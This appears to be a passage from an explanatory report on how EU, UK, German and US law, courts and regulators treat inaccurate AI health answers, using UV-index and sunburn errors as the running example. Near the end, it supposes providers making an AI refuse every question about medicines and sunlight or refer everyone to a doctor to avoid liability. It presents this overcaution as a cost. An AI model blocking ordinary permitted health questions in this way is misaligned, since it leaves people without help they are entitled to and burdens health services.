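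Deciding whether to withhold an AI answer is much easier for the UV index. A free official forecast is usually available, and a search engine can show the number directly, with its place and time. Users then lose almost nothing if the AI answer is withheld, because nobody needs a paragraph of explanation to understand a UV index of 10. If no current reading is available, the search engine can link to the national weather service instead of showing a number.

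For the burn-time question, Google could show the official forecast and limit the AI to explaining who needs more protection, such as people taking doxycycline. Someone with no access to a doctor would still get that information, and the figure they used to plan their afternoon would come from the weather service.

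## What do laws, courts and regulators ask of search providers?

If an AI overview gives the UV index as 3 when it is 10 and someone gets sunburned, the provider has probably not broken any specific rule. Lawmakers mostly wrote the relevant laws with illegal content, medical products or human authors in mind, so each law only partly covers accidental mistakes.

| Regime | What it does | Does it reach an accidentally wrong health answer? | Known enforcement on AI answers |
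|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Services Act | Makes very large search engines assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, if the errors form a pattern | Questions and reviews, but no known penalty |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Makes search services limit illegal content and content harmful to children | Rarely | None known over health errors |
| UK: competition rules | Make Google credit its sources and let publishers opt out | Only indirectly | Decision of June 2026 |
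| Germany: civil law | Lets courts hold Google responsible for false statements in overviews | Possibly | Temporary injunction over a company's reputation |
| US: medical-device law | Regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | Not usually, for general information | None known over search answers |
| US: Section 230 | Protects platforms from liability for other people's content | Unsettled | Not applicable |

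### The EU's duty to look for risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, algorithms and use, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. They must do this every year, and again before launching a feature likely to affect the risks, and they must publish the results.

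Public health is one of these risks. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, includes "unintentional misinformation" in its description of health risks. It also notes researchers' warnings that AI features built into platforms can make health misinformation worse.

Wrong UV answers could therefore fall under the DSA, but a single one wouldn't be a breach. The Commission would have to show that a provider hadn't looked for the problem properly or hadn't done enough about it. It would have a much better case if Google's overviews regularly gave yesterday's UV index and the company had never considered out-of-date readings than if one wrong answer had led to a sunburn.

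Providers have a lot of freedom in how they measure risk. According to Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), the company developed its own method because regulators had given no guidance. It described possible harms in 42 statements and estimated how severe and how likely each would be without safeguards. It then judged how much risk its safeguards left, and concluded that they address the highest risks. The method resembles the NHS matrix, and it is just as hard here to estimate how likely an AI's errors are. The report also describes "highly motivated bad actors" as a primary concern. Looking for abuse wouldn't reveal an error like an overview confusing two towns called Newcastle, because no bad actor is involved.

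The Board lists measures that search engines say they take, such as using human quality raters and directing people to support when they search for self-harm. None of the measures it lists specifically for search engines checks AI health answers, and the Board doesn't endorse any of them as good practice.

### How the Commission has applied it to AI answers

In March 2024, the European Commission asked Google Search, Bing and six social media and video platforms how they were reducing the risks of generative AI, including false information, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Two months later, the Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about Bing that the company had left out of its first reply. *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2024) mentions AI "hallucinations", but the suspected breaches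 concerned elections, not health.

Ferrari (2025) reported in *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* that Google submitted a separate risk assessment for AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, and that the Commission was reviewing it in August 2025. In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to examine AI Overviews and AI Mode. Reuters reported that the request followed a complaint from newspaper publishers, who fear losing readers. The request also covers the risk of AI-generated misinformation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications Regulatory Authority filed request to European Commission*.

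None of these steps focused on health. On 28 May 2026, the Commission decided for the first time that a company had broken the risk-assessment rules. In a case about illegal products, it found that the shopping site Temu had failed to assess its risks diligently. The Commission could make the same criticism of a search engine that had never tested its health answers.

The DSA now also covers part of ChatGPT. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

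The designation most clearly covers answers that use a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search, but that many conversations don't involve a search. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then also have to assess. If it doesn't count, a UV index that ChatGPT made up without searching might not be covered, even though one it found on an old web page would be.

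The EU's AI Act is less relevant. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read, which could help show where an answer came from but not whether it is right.

### Google's own words, according to a Munich court

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled that Google is directly responsible for what its AI Overviews state. The case was about a publishing house and its subsidiary. When people searched for the companies with words such as "scam", overviews said that the companies were known for dubious business practices and linked them to subscription traps. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the overviews had mixed in information about unrelated companies.

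Google argued that it merely displays information from other people's websites. German courts have long accepted this for ordinary search results, where a search engine becomes liable only if someone reports an obvious violation and it fails to act. The Munich court refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews, for several reasons:

- The overview answered the question in its own words ("Yes, there are indications of scams") and arranged the material under its own headings.
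- It made claims that didn't appear in any of the search results.
- Google chose to offer the system and is the only one that can influence its output.
- Google can check an overview by comparing it with the pages it draws on, whereas checking every page on the web would be impossible.
- People can still use the search engine without overviews.

The court also rejected the argument that users can check the links. An overview reads as a complete answer, so users have little reason to look further. Google repeated this argument in its response to the ruling, saying that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026).

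The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which orders Google to stop making these claims but doesn't finally decide the case. Google said it would appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management, and no decision on an appeal appears to have been published.

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions using different laws. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a Hamburg ruling about a chatbot's false statement and a Hamm ruling based on unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question for the whole country. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could break competition law. A group of doctors had objected to an overview about a surgical procedure, but the court found that the overview wasn't wrong when read as a whole.

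### Would the reasoning cover a sunburn?

DeVerna and colleagues think the Munich court's reasoning applies to any system that rewrites its sources into new statements, including a chatbot answering a health question. That seems right on the question of who authored the statements. German civil law protects people's health as well as companies' reputations, but someone suing over a sunburn would face several obstacles that the publishers didn't.

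Whether a court would hold Google responsible may depend first on the kind of error. A single "safe time" that the AI derived from two different pages would be a new statement, much like the claims about the publishers. An out-of-date UV index copied correctly from an old article is less clearly Google's own claim, although Google still chose to present it as the answer. If the overview left out that doxycycline makes skin burn faster, there may be no false statement for a court to prohibit.

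An injunction also does little for someone who has already burned. To get compensation, they would normally have to prove that Google was at fault and that the answer caused the injury. The publishers could show the court what the overviews said, but a person with sunburn may have no copy of the answer and might have burned even without it.

In the 2021 *Krone* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that wrong health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product under EU product-liability law. The Austrian paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. New EU liability rules that apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 explicitly include software, so courts may have to decide whether a wrong burn time in an AI answer is a defect in the software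 or, like the horseradish advice, only bad information.

### The UK

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services to reduce the risk that people encounter illegal content and that children encounter harmful content. Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act can cover AI search. One of its examples was an AI tool that answers a health question with live results from health websites and patient forums.

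However, not every wrong answer from a service covered by the Act is a breach. The Act makes it a crime to send a message that the sender knows is false, intending to cause harm. An AI that mistakes a UV index of 10 for a 3 doesn't meet that description. The rules on children go somewhat further and cover content that encourages taking harmful substances, as well as other kinds of content that could seriously harm a significant number of children. Answers that kept encouraging teenagers to tan at a high UV index might conceivably qualify, but one wrong reading almost certainly wouldn't.

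In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, ordered Google to show clearer links to sources in its AI answers and to let publishers keep their content out of those answers without penalising them in ordinary search. *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Google has nine months to comply, until about March 2027. Google planned to test the opt-out with a small group of UK websites before offering it worldwide.

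The CMA wants to give publishers more bargaining power, so any effect on safety is a by-product. Clearer links would make it easier to notice that a UV index comes from the wrong town, but most people don't open the links. The opt-out could make health answers worse. If a charity withdrew its page on sun protection because overviews were taking its visitors, Google might use a less reliable page instead. But the opt-out would also let a charity stop overviews from repeatedly presenting its advice without the warnings.

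### The US

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, but under its general wellness guidance, updated in January 2026, it largely leaves alone low-risk products that encourage healthy habits.

An app that reminds people to wear a hat when the UV index reaches 3 would normally fall on the wellness side, while one that tells users whether a mole in a photo is melanoma would fall on the medical side. The doxycycline question is closer to the line because it concerns a particular person's medicine, but a general answer resembles the leaflet that comes with the drug. Congress has exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only when it is meant for health professionals, so an AI for patients doesn't qualify.

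The FDA's test for a medical device depends on what the product is for, so it poorly suits a search engine that answers questions about both melanoma and restaurants. TCI Law notes that Google labels overviews on medical topics "for informational purposes only". This supports the argument that an overview isn't a medical device, but a disclaimer alone wouldn't settle the matter if Google promoted the same system for diagnosis.

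Someone who is hurt could also sue, but the claim may be blocked by Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for content that others provide. DeVerna and colleagues say it is unsettled how the law applies to AI summaries and chatbot answers. A provider can argue that an overview only condenses other people's pages, or that the user's question shaped the reply. The injured person can argue that the provider's own system wrote the sentences, as the Munich court accepted. This argument is strongest when the harmful part, such as a miscalculated burn time, appears on none of the source pages.

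Losing that immunity wouldn't automatically make a provider liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A company whose own model writes the answer would find it harder to attribute the error to a separate author, but the injured person would still have to persuade a court that the company owed them a duty of care.

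DeVerna and colleagues want Congress to remove Section 230 protection for harmful AI health content and to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. Malpractice law would cover omissions better than the German ruling does, because its standard is what a competent professional would have done. A pharmacist advising someone about a beach holiday, for example, might well ask what medicines they take. But courts would first have to decide when a chatbot is giving medical guidance, and whether answering "how long can I stay in the sun?" counts.

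### Making harmful answers visible

Lawsuits do little when nobody knows that an AI answer caused the harm, so DeVerna and colleagues propose three ways to create the missing records.

First, users should have a right to see their health exchanges with an AI. The doctors in the bromide case could then have read what ChatGPT had told their patient. Data-protection law in the EU and UK already lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, which should include stored conversations. But the right only helps if the company has kept the answer, since running the same search again may produce a different overview.

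Second, harmful exchanges should go into a system like the one for drug side effects, where doctors and patients report individual cases and investigators look for patterns. AI companies would also disclose problems they had flagged internally. A useful report about a sun-safety answer would include the wording of the question, the full answer, the time and place, and the pages cited. An official reading from the same hour would show whether the answer gave the wrong UV index.

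Such a system would work better for poisonings than for sunburn. The middle illustrative estimate given earlier was 2,000 extra burns per million questions. If one in 1,000 of those burned reported it, there would be two reports, far too few to reveal a pattern. Reports of wrong answers that hurt nobody could be more useful, because ten complaints about the same wrong town would be enough to identify the fault.

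Third, independent researchers should have continuing access to AI systems as people use them, in every language the systems support. DeVerna and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to report their own failures, and that tests before release reveal little about what happens afterwards.

The EU has already put part of this into law. Under the DSA, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can collect publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is requesting internal data to investigate whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A health researcher could similarly ask Google how often overviews about the UV index rely on a page more than a day old. Getting the data may be difficult, since DeVerna and colleagues say that companies have fallen well short of complying with these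 access rules.

In non-binding guidance first published in 2024, the World Health Organization also recommends that governments require independent audits of large AI models in health after they go into large-scale use, and that the results be public. The guidance covers patients who use these models to look into symptoms and treatments.

### Privacy, cost and over-removal

Records that help investigators can also expose users. A conversation about sunburn might reveal someone's medicines, their location and when they will be away from home. DeVerna and colleagues themselves warn that AI companies could sell or leak health conversations, and that wider access needs rules about who sees what. Keeping every exchange in case of harm would also conflict with users' wishes to delete them. A reporting button that saves only the reported exchange, with the user's consent, would avoid much of this,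 but it would miss cases where the user never realises the answer was wrong.

When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can test how assistants respond without seeing private conversations. The test of live UV readings suggested earlier, run on four assistants in 100 towns every day for a month, would take 12,000 questions and no personal data. Reports of harm cost more to handle because someone with medical training has to read them and work out whether the AI contributed. Large companies can afford that more easily than small ones, so a rule that applied to every provider could discourage new competitors. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users limits that problem but leaves out small tools that may be less safe.

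Strict liability rules could also lead providers to remove useful answers. TCI Law points out that Google could avoid cases like the one in Munich by never letting its AI write anything negative about a company, but people who ask whether an email is a scam would then get no help. Similarly, an AI could refuse every question about medicines and sunlight, or send everybody who asks to a doctor. The surge in calls to French poison centres suggests that sending everybody to a doctor could strain health services.

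Google appears to have had a narrower option in the Munich case. After the publishers sent a formal warning letter, the same searches produced summaries without the disputed claims. But fixing an error after a complaint is much easier than preventing every error.

DeVerna and colleagues also suggest that AI systems answer health questions only from sources that medical societies have vetted. That would probably improve the answer about doxycycline. But applied literally, the rule would exclude the weather service, which has the correct UV index, so it would need an exception for official forecasts.
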